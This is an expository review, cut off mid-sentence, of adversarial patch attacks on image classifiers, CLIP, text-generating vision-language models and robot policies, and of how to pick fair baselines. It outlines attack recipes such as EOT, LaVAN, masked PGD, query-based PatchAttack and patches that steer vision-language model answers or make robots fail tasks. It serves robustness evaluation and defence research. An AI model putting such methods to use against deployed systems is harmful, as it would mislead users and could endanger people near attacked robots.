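# Adversarial patch baselines and how to compare them on image classifiers and vision-language models

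## What an adversarial patch is and what a baseline is for

An adversarial patch is a confined region of an image whose pixels an attacker has optimised to change a model's output. It can be a square of pixels in a digital photograph or a printed sticker placed in front of a camera. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea with a sticker that made an image classifier label a photograph of a banana as a toaster. Researchers have since proposed many other patch attacks and defences. They usually support a new method with a table comparing it with a few older attacks, called baselines. The value of this comparison depends on how large the patches were, what the attacker knew about the model, and what counted as success.

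### The mask equation

Pasting a patch into an image is a simple operation:

x_adv = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

Here x is the original image, an array of pixel values. The mask m is an array of the same size, with 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere. The array p holds the patch's pixel values, and ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. *Jujutsu* (Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023) and *CertMask* (2025), two papers on defences, both use this equation for the attack, though *CertMask* uses different letters.

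Suppose x is a strip of four greyscale pixels, (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4), where 0 is black and 1 is white. Let the mask be m = (0, 0, 1, 1) and the patch be p = (0, 0, 0, 1). The term with x becomes (0.2, 0.5, 0, 0), the term with p becomes (0, 0, 0, 1), and their sum is (0.2, 0.5, 0, 1). The two pixels on the left are unchanged, and the patch replaces the two on the right. The area fraction, which is the number of patch pixels divided by the total number of pixels, is one half here. For a 50×50 patch on a 224×224 image, a common input size for classifiers, it is about 5%.

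In an older family of attacks, the attacker may alter every pixel of the image, but none by more than a small amount ε, the pixel bound. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) writes this limit as an ℓ∞ constraint. With ε = 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a pixel of value 100 has to stay between 92 and 108. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) defines the patch attacker as one who alters a restricted region with no limit on magnitude, so a pixel inside a classic patch can take any value on the scale. Each kind of attacker can make changes the other can't, so a model that resists small changes across the whole image may still fail against a patch in one corner.

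Some attacks fall in between because they are local but also limit the pixel values the attacker can use. Brown and colleagues also made camouflaged patches, whose pixels had to stay within ε of a chosen picture. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides each image into 49 tiles, lets its attack, HardPatch, alter at most four of them, and in most experiments imposes a bound of 16/255. Both attacks are called patches, but they give the attacker far less freedom than a classic patch does.

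### One patch for many images

The mask equation leaves open where the values of p come from. In the simplest case the attacker has one image in hand and adjusts p by gradient descent until the model gets that image wrong. This yields a per-image patch. Brown and colleagues wanted a universal patch, one that works on almost any image, and chose p to maximise an average:

p̂ = argmax_p E_{x∼X, t∼T, l∼L} [ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

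A(p, x, l, t) is the image produced by applying transformation t to the patch p and pasting the result into x at location l. It amounts to the mask equation with a movable mask. Pr(ŷ | …) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the target class ŷ, and E is the average over random draws of image, transformation and location. At each optimisation step, the attacker draws a few combinations, computes how the average would change with each pixel of p, and adjusts the pixel values slightly. The method is a variant of expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and colleagues had developed for 3D-printed objects.

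Averaging over images makes the patch independent of the background. A patch tuned to one photograph can exploit a quirk that other images don't share, such as a prediction that was already close to changing. Averaging over locations means the attacker doesn't have to control where the patch ends up. Averaging over transformations makes the patch tolerate rotation and changes of scale, and, in the physical attacks that *AdvScene* (2026) describes, changes of perspective and brightness. EOT remains the common choice for such attacks. It doesn't guarantee that a patch will work under conditions outside the distributions X, T and L, and two patches "trained with EOT" may have used quite different distributions.

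Because the objective uses the logarithm of the target class's probability, raising that probability from 0.01 to 0.1 adds as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1. The optimisation therefore gains most from images where the target class is still improbable, and little from those where the patch already works.

### Attack settings

Whether a patch is per-image or universal is one of three choices that define an attack's setting. Another is the goal. A targeted attack has to produce a particular output and an untargeted attack any wrong one. The remaining choice is the attacker's access to the model, for which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the usual vocabulary:

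- White-box: the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients.
- Black-box: the attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs. In a score-based attack the outputs include confidence scores. In a decision-based attack, also called hard-label, the attacker gets the final label and nothing more.
- Grey-box: anything in between. In work on vision-language models, Ai and colleagues use the term for an attacker who has the image encoder but not the rest.

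An attacker without access to the victim model can also use a transfer attack, which means building the patch on a substitute model and hoping that it works on the victim.

Per-image patches are easier to make than universal ones, untargeted patches are easier than targeted ones, and white-box attacks are easier than black-box ones. An attacker making per-image patches could use one universal patch on every image, so the best per-image attack does at least as well as the best universal one. In symbols, for any measure g of how well patch p succeeds on image x, the average over x of max_p g(p, x) is at least as large as max_p of the average over x of g(p, x). A targeted patch that makes a classifier label a dog "toaster" also meets the untargeted goal, which any of the other 998 wrong labels in the standard 1,000-class ImageNet set would meet too. A white-box attacker can ignore the gradients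 and run a black-box attack.

These inequalities hold for the best possible attack in each setting, but particular algorithms can violate them. Carlini and colleagues note that targeting each wrong class in turn sometimes beats a single untargeted attack. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) used random search to alter 50 scattered pixels per image, using only the model's scores, and raised the error of VGG, an older image classifier, to 98.2%, compared with 87.0% for a gradient attack with full access. They attribute such failures to the discrete choice of which pixels to alter, which gradient methods handle badly. Ai and colleagues report a success of 0.81 for their hard-label attack and 0.72 for a score-based one, even though an attacker who has the scores also has the label.

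Croce and colleagues tested patches in several settings on the same VGG classifier. Their own method, Patch-RS, is also a random search that needs only the classifier's output scores.

| Patch | Size (area fraction) | Access and method | Success on VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-image, untargeted | 20×20 (0.8%) | White-box, gradients | 98.3% |
| Per-image, untargeted | 20×20 (0.8%) | Scores, Patch-RS, up to 10,000 queries | 87.8% |
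| Per-image, targeted | 40×40 (3.2%) | White-box, gradients | 99.4% |
| Per-image, targeted | 40×40 (3.2%) | Scores, Patch-RS, up to 50,000 queries | 72.7% |
| Universal, targeted | 50×50 (5.0%) | Scores, Patch-RS, up to 100,000 queries | 70.8% |
| Universal, targeted | 50×50 (5.0%) | Transfer from a ResNet, gradients | 3.3% |

The top and bottom rows differ by 95 percentage points, even though the patch in the bottom row was more than six times as large. The two attacks had different tasks and used different algorithms, so the gap does not show that the top one is thirty times as good, or how much harder the universal transfer task is. In the white-box rows, the targeted patch had four times the area of the untargeted one. Without the size column, a reader could wrongly conclude that hitting a chosen class is slightly easier than causing any error.

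*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics and embodied models, concludes that success rates from different threat models or objectives are not directly comparable. Brown and colleagues remark that a universal, targeted, black-box patch has to be significantly larger than a per-image, untargeted, white-box one. When Ai and colleagues turned HardPatch into a universal attack, it needed more queries and scored lower, which they explain by noting that the regions a model is sensitive to vary from image to image.

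### Four kinds of victim model

The possible effects of an attack depend on what the model outputs. A fixed-label classifier such as VGG scores each class on a predefined list and returns the class with the highest score. The list is part of the model, so a wrong answer is easy to recognise.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, classifies images using labels that the user supplies. Its image encoder and text encoder each turn their input into an embedding, a list of numbers, with matching pictures and captions close together. To classify an image, the user writes one caption per label ("a photo of a dog") and takes the caption whose embedding is most similar to the image's. A patch attack on CLIP shifts the image embedding. Because the result also depends on the user's captions, the same patched image can be classified correctly with ten candidate captions but incorrectly with a thousand.

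A text-generating vision-language model (VLM), such as LLaVA-1.5 or BLIP-2, takes an image and a prompt and writes an answer. Ai and colleagues attacked both of these open models, among others. The prompt is part of the test because a patch that makes the model answer one question wrongly may not affect its answer to another. A patch may also change the wording of an answer without making it wrong.

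A vision-language-action model (VLA) controls a robot. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) divides the usual design into an image encoder, a language encoder for the instruction, and a vision-language backbone that combines the two and outputs an action vector. A slightly wrong movement may be harmless or may make the robot fail its task, so the researcher has to decide whether to count altered actions or failed tasks.

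The image encoder in many of these systems is a vision transformer. It cuts the image into a grid of equal squares, often 16×16 pixels each, and turns each square into a vector called a token. Its layers combine information from all the tokens, so altered pixels in one square can affect the representation of the whole image. Papers often call these squares "patches" too, so "patch size" in a VLM paper may mean the size of a square rather than the size of an adversarial patch.

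### What a baseline is for

Suppose a new patch attack succeeds on 80% of images. The attack may be strong, or the patch may have been large, the model fragile or the rule for success lenient. A baseline is an existing attack that the researcher runs with the same patch size, model and success rule, so that a difference between the two success rates is evidence about the attacks themselves.

A comparison may ask which attack is stronger or which model is weaker, and one table can invite both readings. Ai and colleagues ran several attacks on three VLMs and scored how close the model's text came to the attacker's target text, with higher scores for stronger attacks. Three of their rows, for images from the MS-COCO dataset, are these:

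| Attack | BLIP-2 | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MF-it (whole-image noise) | 0.602 | 0.571 | 0.549 |
| Patch of Brown and colleagues | 0.698 | 0.719 | 0.732 |
| HardPatch | 0.841 | 0.845 | 0.865 |

Each column of the table ranks the attacks, and HardPatch ranks first for every model. How much that result means depends on the test conditions. Ai and colleagues set a pixel bound of 8/255 to make the comparison fair. If that bound applied to every row, the older patch could not change pixels by any amount, as a classic patch can, and the middle row shows how a restricted version of that attack performs.

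Each row of the table ranks the models under one attack, and the rankings differ between rows. LLaVA-1.5 looks the weakest of the three under HardPatch and the most robust under MF-it. The differences between models are also small, at most 0.053, compared with gaps of more than 0.2 between attacks. A single baseline therefore cannot show which model is weaker. Carlini and colleagues recommend running a varied set of attacks under one threat model and recording, for each image, whether any of them succeeded. Each attack also has to be optimised separately on each model, because testing a patch made on one model against another measures how well it transfers.

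## Patch attacks used as baselines on image classifiers

Papers on image classifiers often use the same few patch attacks as baselines. These attacks have different goals, such as making a sticker that works anywhere or finding the smallest region that can fool a network, so their patch sizes, budgets and success criteria also differ. The right baseline for a new attack is the one with the most similar task.

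### The universal patch of Brown and colleagues

The oldest of these baselines is the toaster sticker from 2017. Brown and colleagues trained it on random ImageNet photographs, changing its position, scale and rotation from one image to the next. They then compared four conditions:

- White-box ensemble: they trained one patch jointly on five ImageNet classifiers (Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19) and averaged its success rate over the same five.
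- White-box, single model: they trained and tested the patch on one classifier.
- Black-box: they trained the patch on four of the classifiers and tested it on the fifth, which they had left out of the training.
- Control: they pasted in a picture of a real toaster.

Each patch size was tested on 400 randomly chosen test images, with the patch pasted at a random position in each. The control, a picture of a toaster, did much worse than the optimised patches. Without this control, some of the patch's success could have been due to the classifier correctly recognising a toaster in the image.

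Brown and colleagues published their success rates only as curves in a plot. The figures that later papers quote come from *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018), which reports that a white-box patch must cover roughly 10% of the image to reach about 90% success, and a disguised patch roughly 35%. The original paper also doesn't give the number of optimisation steps, so anyone who reruns the attack has to choose one, and two papers can report quite different strengths for "the patch of Brown et al."

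Whether a patch is trained on one model or several matters even more. *PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) used the method to make a patch for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, training on VGG19 alone, with an area of 8.95%. The patches produced the target class 98.2% of the time on VGG19, but at most 1.7% of the time on four other networks, including ResNet-50. The accuracy of those four networks fell by 10 to 16 percentage points, though a blank patch of the same size might have caused part of that drop by covering the object. A researcher who wants a transfer baseline therefore needs the version trained on several models, because the single-model version so rarely produces the target class on other networks that almost any new transfer attack will beat it.

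This baseline is best compared with another universal, targeted patch that has to work at positions the attacker doesn't control. Beating it with a per-image attack is easier because the attack only has to work on one image.

### LaVAN

The name LaVAN stands for "localized and visible adversarial noise". Karmon and colleagues had no interest in printing their patches. They wanted to know how small a region could mislead a classifier without covering the main object, so they dropped the random scaling and rotation. They also changed the loss. Brown and colleagues maximise the log-probability of the target class, while LaVAN maximises a difference between two scores:

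M(target | x′) − M(source | x′)

Here x′ is the patched image, and M is the score that the network gives a class before the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities. Because probabilities have to sum to one, a change in one class's probability changes the others. The raw scores don't have this constraint, and Karmon and colleagues found that using them made the optimisation converge faster. The attack on a single image runs as follows:

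1. Paste an all-zero patch into the image at the chosen position.
2. Run the classifier and compute the gradients of the target class's score and of the top class's score.
3. Change the patch pixels so that the target's score rises and the top class's score falls.
4. If the patch has to be a valid image, clip its pixels back to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat until the target class reaches 90% probability, or stop after 10,000 iterations.

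The formula lowers the score of the class that the network originally predicted, but the written algorithm lowers the score of the highest-scoring class. If an implementation recomputes the top class at every iteration, the two terms cancel as soon as the target scores highest, and the patch stops changing before it reaches 90%. An implementer has to use either the original class or the highest-scoring class other than the target, and should say which.

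Karmon and colleagues tested the attack on Inception v3, which takes images of 299×299 pixels. Their patch measured 42×42 pixels, or 2.0% of the image, and sat near a corner. They ran it in two pixel ranges. In what they call the image domain, pixels stay between 0 and 1. In the network domain they can take any value, including values that no image file can store and no camera can record. The results in the paper are these:

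| Version | Pixel values | Target class with at least 90% probability | Target class ranked first | Original class no longer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-image, fixed position | Any | 79% | 91% | 98% |
| Transferable | Any | 43% | 89% | 100% |
| Transferable | Valid only | 28.3% | 74.1% | 78.9% |

The first row contains the paper's best-known result, which holds only for out-of-range pixels. Karmon and colleagues give no success rate for per-image patches with valid pixels, so researchers testing a new attack that keeps to valid pixels have no published per-image number to compare it with and must rerun LaVAN with clipping. The sample size is also unclear, because Karmon and colleagues report 100 combinations of image, target class and position in the description of the experiment, 79% of 110 in the results, and 75 successes out of 100 in a later passage.

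Moving a per-image patch by a single pixel was enough to return the network to the original class with high confidence. For the transferable version, Karmon and colleagues drew a random image from a set of 100 and a random position at every iteration, and stopped when the target class had reached 90% probability 30 times in a row. They made patches for 14 target classes and tested them in the bottom right corner of 100 new images. This version resembles the attack of Brown and colleagues but uses a different loss and no scaling or rotation.

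Scores varied widely with the target class. On photographs of bananas, the average target score was 0.98 for the valid-pixel "baseball" patch and 0.06 for the "volcano" patch. Karmon and colleagues suggest that classes with a global structure, such as volcanoes, are harder to imitate in a small square than classes with a local texture. If a new attack and its baseline target different classes, the difference in their success rates may come from the classes rather than the attacks.

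Later papers use the name LaVAN for both versions. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) describes LaVAN as image-specific, while *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* (Li and Ji, 2021) describes its patches as transferable across images and locations. The image-specific version suits comparisons with digital attacks that optimise one patch for one image at a known position, while the transferable version suits comparisons with universal patches that are not meant to be printed.

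### Masked projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack on whole images. At each step it computes how the classifier's loss on the correct label changes with every pixel, moves each pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the loss, and clips the result to the pixel bound ε. Masked PGD does the same inside the patch and leaves the rest of the image alone. In the notation of Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *PatchZero*, slightly simplified, the update inside the patch is

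x_{t+1} = C_ε { x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(x_t, y)) }

where ℓ is the loss, y the correct label, α the step size and C_ε the clipping. With α = 0.01, a pixel of value 0.40 moves to 0.41 if a brighter pixel would increase the loss, and to 0.39 if a darker one would. A targeted version lowers the loss on the target label instead.

Masked PGD needs no generator, texture library or special loss, and it works on any model with a gradient. Xu and colleagues chose it partly because they could apply it unchanged to classifiers, object detectors and video models, and they found it stronger than attacks designed for a single task. This makes it a good first baseline for any white-box per-image attack. If a new method can't beat masked PGD with the same patch, its extra components haven't made it stronger, though it may have other advantages, such as being harder to see.

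Xu and colleagues attacked ImageNet images with rectangular patches covering 2% of the image at random positions. They ran masked PGD for 100 steps of size 0.01. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1 and could change by up to 1.0, so the attack was effectively unbounded. It reduced the accuracy of an undefended ResNet-50 from 81.6% to 14.4%. Masked AutoPGD, a variant that adjusts its own step size, reduced it to 9.4%, even though it could change each pixel by at most 0.3. Masked PGD reduced accuracy less despite its looser bound, so its optimisation must have missed better patches within that bound. One likely reason is the small step size, since a pixel needs all 100 steps in the same direction to go from black to white.

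The limit on how much masked PGD can change each pixel varies between papers. Dutta and Zhang set it to 16/255, or about 0.06, because they were studying patches that people don't notice. Their masked PGD row and that of Xu and colleagues therefore allow the attacker very different amounts of change. A comparison with a classic patch needs masked PGD without an effective bound.

Plain masked PGD also doesn't optimise the position of the patch. *LaVAN*'s corners and Xu and colleagues' random positions are convenient, but a patch is more effective in some positions than in others. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020) describes an attack that optimises the patch's position along with its pixels. One setting uses 50 iterations and three random restarts. If a new attack optimises its patch's position, a baseline that does the same is a fairer comparison.

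### PatchAttack

All the attacks described so far need gradients. PatchAttack, by Yang and colleagues, needs only the classifier's output scores. It builds its patches from ready-made textures so that it doesn't have to search over every pixel.

Yang and colleagues first built a library of textures. For each ImageNet class, they ran training images through VGG19, cut out the parts that mattered for the classification, and recorded which features tended to occur together, which is a common way to describe texture. They grouped these records into 30 clusters per class and generated one texture image for each cluster, which gave 30,000 images.

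The attack on a given photograph then goes like this:

1. A small neural network, the agent, picks a texture image of the target class, a square to cut from it, and a place in the photograph to paste the square.
2. The victim classifier scores the result.
3. The agent receives a reward that rises with the score of the target class or, in an untargeted attack, falls with the score of the correct one. It adjusts its choices by reinforcement learning, which makes well-rewarded choices more likely.
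4. If the attack still fails when this agent has finished training, a new agent adds another square on top of the earlier ones, up to a fixed number.

In the untargeted test on 1,000 ImageNet images, the attack could place up to eight squares, each covering 2% of the image. It lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 72.8% to 0.3%, using an average of 3.1% of the image and 983 queries. In the targeted test, it could place up to ten squares of 4% each and produced the target class on 99.7% of images, using an average of 10.0% of the image and 8,643 queries. The paper summarizes these results as over 99% success at about 3% and 10% of the image. Those areas are average totals for several squares, and the targeted attack could cover up to 40% of a hard image, so it is a different attack from a single patch of exactly 10%.

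The baseline in the main comparison was an older attack that pastes grey rectangles and looks for good positions by random sampling. It reached the target class on 23% of images while covering 72% of the picture, which makes reinforcement learning look overwhelmingly better. In an appendix, however, Yang and colleagues gave random sampling access to the same colours and textures. Their targeted results on ResNet-50 separate the two ingredients:

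| Patch content | Search method | Target class reached | Average area | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain colours | Random sampling | 24.8% | 69.6% | 50,000 |
| Plain colours | Reinforcement learning | 25.9% | 18.5% | 28,361 |
| Textures | Random sampling | 99.8% | 10.9% | 14,345 |
| Textures | Reinforcement learning | 99.7% | 10.0% | 8,643 |

The textures account for almost all of the gain in success. With textures available, reinforcement learning reduces queries by about 40% and patch area slightly. Comparing against only the first baseline would have led readers to credit the wrong part of the method.

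PatchAttack is a suitable baseline for score-based, per-image attacks that may place more than one patch. Its query count excludes the work of building the library, which required the ImageNet training set and full access to a VGG network, but not to the victim model. Patch-RS, the random search by Croce and colleagues, better matches an attacker without such a library. It starts from random coloured squares and alternates between changing the patch and moving it.

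### Patches from a generator

Li and Ji's attack, GDPA, creates per-image patches with a generator, a neural network that takes an image as input and outputs both a pattern and a position for the patch. Training adjusts the generator's weights to raise the victim model's loss, using gradients passed back through the victim and the operation that positions the patch. Once trained, the generator needs only one pass to produce a patch for each new image.

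GDPA pastes the patch with the usual mask equation but lets the mask take values between 0 and 1. A setting, α, controls how visible the patch is. At α = 1, the pattern replaces the original pixels, as in a classic patch. At α = 0.4, the value Dutta and Zhang used, each pixel moves only 40% of the way from its original value to the pattern's. GDPA results are therefore hard to interpret without their α.

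On ImageNet, with patches covering 1% of the image and no target class, GDPA succeeded on 96.3% of images and LaVAN on 89.2%. With a target class, the rates were 89.3% and 86.3%. When Li and Ji placed GDPA's patches at random positions, its success rate fell to 91.6% without a target and 79.3% with one. The targeted rate is below LaVAN's, so GDPA's lead there comes from its learned positions rather than a better pattern. With patches covering 10% of the image, both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time, so their rates differed by less than one percentage point.

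Li and Ji also report that GDPA is 40 to 50 times faster than attacks that run a separate optimisation for each image. It processed 470 face images in 2.8 seconds, while PGD with 50 steps per image took 108 seconds. These times exclude training. GDPA's generator was trained on 3,178 images for 30 epochs, or about 95,000 patched images. The PGD attack took 23,500 steps in total. If one training pass takes about as much computation as one PGD step, GDPA needs less computation overall only when it attacks more than roughly 1,900 images.

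A generator-based baseline is necessary when a new method also trains a generator, or when its main claimed advantage is producing many patches quickly. Adversarial training needs this speed because the model learns from a constant supply of attacked images, and Li and Ji designed GDPA with that use in mind. For a test on a few hundred images, masked PGD is simpler and has fewer settings to get wrong.

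### Attacks designed for vision transformers

The early patch attacks were developed on convolutional networks, whose layers process small neighbourhoods of pixels. In a vision transformer, each token can draw on all the others through attention. The model compares the token's query vector with the key vector of every token, and a softmax turns the similarities into weights that set how much each token contributes. *Give Me Your Attention* (2022) argues that attacks built for convolutional networks may be suboptimal on such models, and introduces a family of losses called Attention-Fool. These losses increase the similarity between the queries and the key of a token that contains the patch. When this works, tokens all over the image take their information from the patch. Researchers can add these losses to an existing gradient attack such as masked PGD.

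*Patch-Fool* (2022) selects one or a few of the squares into which the transformer divides its input, and optimises the pixels inside without limiting their values. On a 224×224 image with 16×16 squares, one square covers 0.5% of the image. The patch must align with the model's grid. In *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, Shao (2023) criticises earlier work on transformers for assuming this alignment, since an attacker with a sticker can't guarantee it. Shao uses a generator-like network to create G-Patch, which aims to make the model predict a chosen class wherever the patch is placed. G-Patch is a better baseline for universal or printed patches, and Patch-Fool is better for digital patches optimised for each image.

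Attention-based patch attacks depend on how the attacked model computes attention. In a deformable transformer, each query attends to only a few keys, which depend on the query itself. *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches* (2023) reports that attention-based patch attacks are ineffective on these models because no single key can attract all the queries. The failure of such an attack on a deformable transformer is therefore weak evidence that the model is robust.

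When the patch is large, the older attacks are strong enough baselines for at least some transformers. Dutta and Zhang tested two sizes of Swin Transformer with patches covering 14% of the image, and both Brown and colleagues' patch and LaVAN reached the target class on at least 97.9% of images. A transformer-specific baseline is worth including when the patch is small, or when a paper claims that a transformer resists patches better than a convolutional network does. A general attack that misses a weakness specific to transformers would make that claim look true.

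### How two attacks became the default pair

The patch of Brown and colleagues and LaVAN appeared within months of each other, and Karmon and colleagues described the two as largely complementary. The patch of Brown and colleagues is large and universal, while LaVAN covers 2% of the image and can be tailored to it. Researchers soon adopted both for testing defences. In *Local Gradients Smoothing*, Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018) tested a defence that smooths regions where neighbouring pixels differ abruptly, and reported accuracies of about 71% under LaVAN and 90.5% under the patch of Brown and colleagues.

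Those two figures come from different experiments. For LaVAN, Naseer and colleagues attacked all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set, using patches of 2% to 4% and up to 1,000 iterations per image. The undefended Inception v3 was still 11.0% accurate against the smallest patch. For the other attack they used patches of 10%, which they thought would hide too many objects if pasted at random across the whole set. They instead prepared 1,000 images on which the attack had already succeeded with at least 90% confidence, so the undefended accuracy was 0% by construction. The defended model's accuracy on these attacked images was 90.5%, higher than its 71.1% on clean validation images. The 1,000 images were evidently easier than average, so comparing the two accuracies doesn't show which attack the defence handles better.

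Both attacks are still used as baselines. Dutta and Zhang include them, calling the first "Google Patch", and add GDPA and masked PGD. *Filtered-ViT* (2025), which presents a defence against multiple simultaneous patches, bases its evaluation on LaVAN, partly because a patch covering 1% of the image can reliably cause misclassification. That reliability depends on the victim model. In Li and Ji's untargeted tests, LaVAN patches of that size succeeded on 89.2% of ImageNet images but only 31.9% of faces and 33.4% of traffic signs.

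These rates also reflect a small iteration budget. Li and Ji ran LaVAN for 50 iterations, compared with 1,000 in the tests by Naseer and colleagues and 10,000 in the original paper. Using the same attack name in a table can hide such differences in iteration count, and beating a baseline that stopped early does not make a new attack more credible.

A more serious problem is that both attacks produce conspicuous patches, and many defences look for conspicuous regions. Dutta and Zhang made targeted patches covering 14% of the image for an undefended ResNet-50 and passed the patched images through six defences that try to find and remove the patch. The table gives the percentage of images that the classifier still assigned to the target class:

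| Defence | Patch of Brown and colleagues | LaVAN | GDPA (α = 0.4) | Masked PGD (ε = 16/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jedi | 46.8 | 50.9 | 67.1 | 68.2 |
| Jujutsu | 0.0 | 0.3 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| SAC | 2.7 | 3.8 | 7.4 | 11.6 |
| Digital watermarking | 1.4 | 54.0 | 1.3 | 79.0 |
| DIFFender | 35.5 | 53.2 | 57.0 | 95.7 |
| DiffPAD | 33.2 | 39.8 | 52.1 | 92.1 |

Masked PGD gets past Jujutsu 95.1% of the time, even though it can change each pixel only slightly. Tests with only the usual pair of attacks would suggest that Jujutsu stops almost every patch. The classic threat model allows any pixel values in the patch, including values close to the originals, so Masked PGD's success counts against the defence under that model too. The ranking of the attacks also depends on the defence. LaVAN does far better than GDPA against digital watermarking but far worse against Jujutsu, so no single baseline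 can replace the others.

Brown and colleagues suggested that patches work by being more salient to the network than real objects. *LaVAN*, by Karmon and colleagues, tested this by computing which pixels would need to change for the network to give the right answer. The region with the largest changes overlapped the patch in at most 5.4% of cases. Despite this early evidence against the idea, defences that search for the most salient region became common.

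Attacks that don't account for a defence can also make it look stronger than it is, whichever baseline they come from. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) retested local gradients smoothing and digital watermarking with a simple iterative gradient attack using 42×42 pixel patches. When the attack used gradients from the classifier alone, accuracy was 78% with local gradients smoothing and 56% with digital watermarking. When it also accounted for how the defence processes the image, accuracy fell to 14% and 13%. Adding more attacks of the first kind wouldn't have exposed this weakness. Naseer and colleagues had tried an attack of the second kind on local gradients smoothing, their own defence, and found it resistant, so one failed attack doesn't show that a defence is robust.

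One way to choose a baseline is to start from the new attack's setting. In the table, "either" means the attack has both targeted and untargeted forms.

| Baseline | Setting | Transformations while optimising | Access | Like-for-like comparison for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of Brown and colleagues | Universal, targeted | Random position, scale and rotation | White-box, or transfer from several models | Universal patches for printing or for unknown positions |
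| LaVAN, per-image | Per-image, targeted | None | White-box | Digital per-image patches at a known position |
| LaVAN, transferable | Universal, targeted | Random position | White-box | Digital universal patches |
| Masked PGD | Per-image, either | None | White-box | Any white-box per-image patch with the same pixel bound |
| PatchAttack | Per-image, either | None; the search chooses positions | Output scores | Query-based attacks that may place several patches |
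| GDPA | Per-image, either | None; the generator chooses the position | White-box while training the generator | Other generators, and attacks that claim speed |
| Attention-Fool | That of the gradient attack to which it adds a loss | Those of that attack | White-box | Patches on transformers with ordinary attention |
| Patch-Fool | Per-image, untargeted | None; the attack chooses a square of the model's grid | White-box | Small digital patches aligned with a transformer's grid |

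## Patch attacks used as baselines on vision-language models

Papers on vision-language models have no default pair of baselines like LaVAN and the patch by Brown and colleagues. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers compared new patches with whole-image attacks, reduced versions of their own method, or an ordinary picture. Two papers on attacks against the same model may have no baseline in common.

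### Which attacks appear in the tables

The first patch attacks on vision-language models had few earlier attacks to use as baselines. Iablochnikov and Rogachev (2024), in *Attacks on Multimodal Models*, trained patches against CLIP's image encoder and compared them with a picture of a cake. Lu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, introduced AnyDoor and compared three forms of it with one another. Liu, Yang and colleagues, in *Pandora's Box* (NeurIPS 2024), made a universal patch using the model's answers to queries. Their main table compares the patch with clean images and with a version of the attack that lacks one component. For two older attacks, MF-Attack and CroPA, they copied the published scores instead of rerunning the attacks.

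By 2026, researchers had more existing attacks to rerun as baselines. *Spatial-Spectral Homogeneous Attacks on Physical-World Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Chen and Hu, AAAI 2026) compares a camouflaged patch with MF-Attack, CroPA and AnyDoor. *PhysPatch* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) targets models that interpret driving scenes and uses eight baselines, only two of which were originally patch attacks.

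Work on robot policies followed the same pattern. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) found no directly comparable baseline and adapted an attack on classifiers. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), from a different team, could use the three attacks introduced in the 2024 paper.

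| Paper | Victim models | Baselines | Patch | Attacker's access | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iablochnikov and Rogachev | CLIP variants, LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-OneVision | Picture of a cake, clean images | 32×32 or 64×64 | Gradients of CLIP's image encoder | Target label ranked first, or in the top five |
| Lu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 | Other forms of the same attack | Four 32×32 corners, or a 6-pixel border | White-box | Answer matches or contains the target sentence |
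| Liu, Yang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4, Flamingo, BLIP-2 | Reduced version; published scores of MF-Attack and CroPA | 64×64 | Text answers, 70,000 queries | Similarity of the answer to the target |
| Liu, Chen and Hu | The same four | MF-Attack, CroPA, AnyDoor | 128×128 | Text answers, 10,000 queries | Similarity, and two kinds of match |
| Guo and colleagues | Three open and nine commercial models | Two patch attacks, six whole-image attacks | 120×120 in a 1600×900 image (1%) | Transfer from CLIP encoders | GPT-4o judges success |
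| Wang and colleagues (2024) | Four versions of OpenVLA | Adapted classifier attack, random noise | Small patch in the camera's view | White-box | Failed tasks, size of the action error |
| Wang and colleagues (2026) | OpenVLA, Hume | UADA, UPA, TMA | 42×42 | Gradients, first frames of a task | Failed or delayed tasks |

The share of an image that a patch covers depends on the image size as well as the patch size. A 128×128 patch covers 33% of a 224×224 image but 15% of a 336×336 one, and both input sizes are common among vision-language models.

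The names of the baselines also need checking, because they are not consistent across papers. MF-Attack and the baseline called AttackVLM in *PhysPatch* are the same work, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2023. Ai and colleagues list one variant of it as MF-it. The IAP in *PhysPatch* is an infrared patch designed to fool object detectors and is unrelated to the *IAP* of Dutta and Zhang. In work on robots, UPA is the "untargeted position-aware attack" of 2024, but the UPA in UPA-RFAS, an attack by Kot and Jiang in *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), stands for "universal patch attack".

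### From a class to a caption

In a patch attack on CLIP, the user's captions take the place of a classifier's classes. Let x be the embedding of the patched image and y_j the embedding of caption j, each scaled to length 1, so that x·y_j is their cosine similarity. The probability of the target caption k is then

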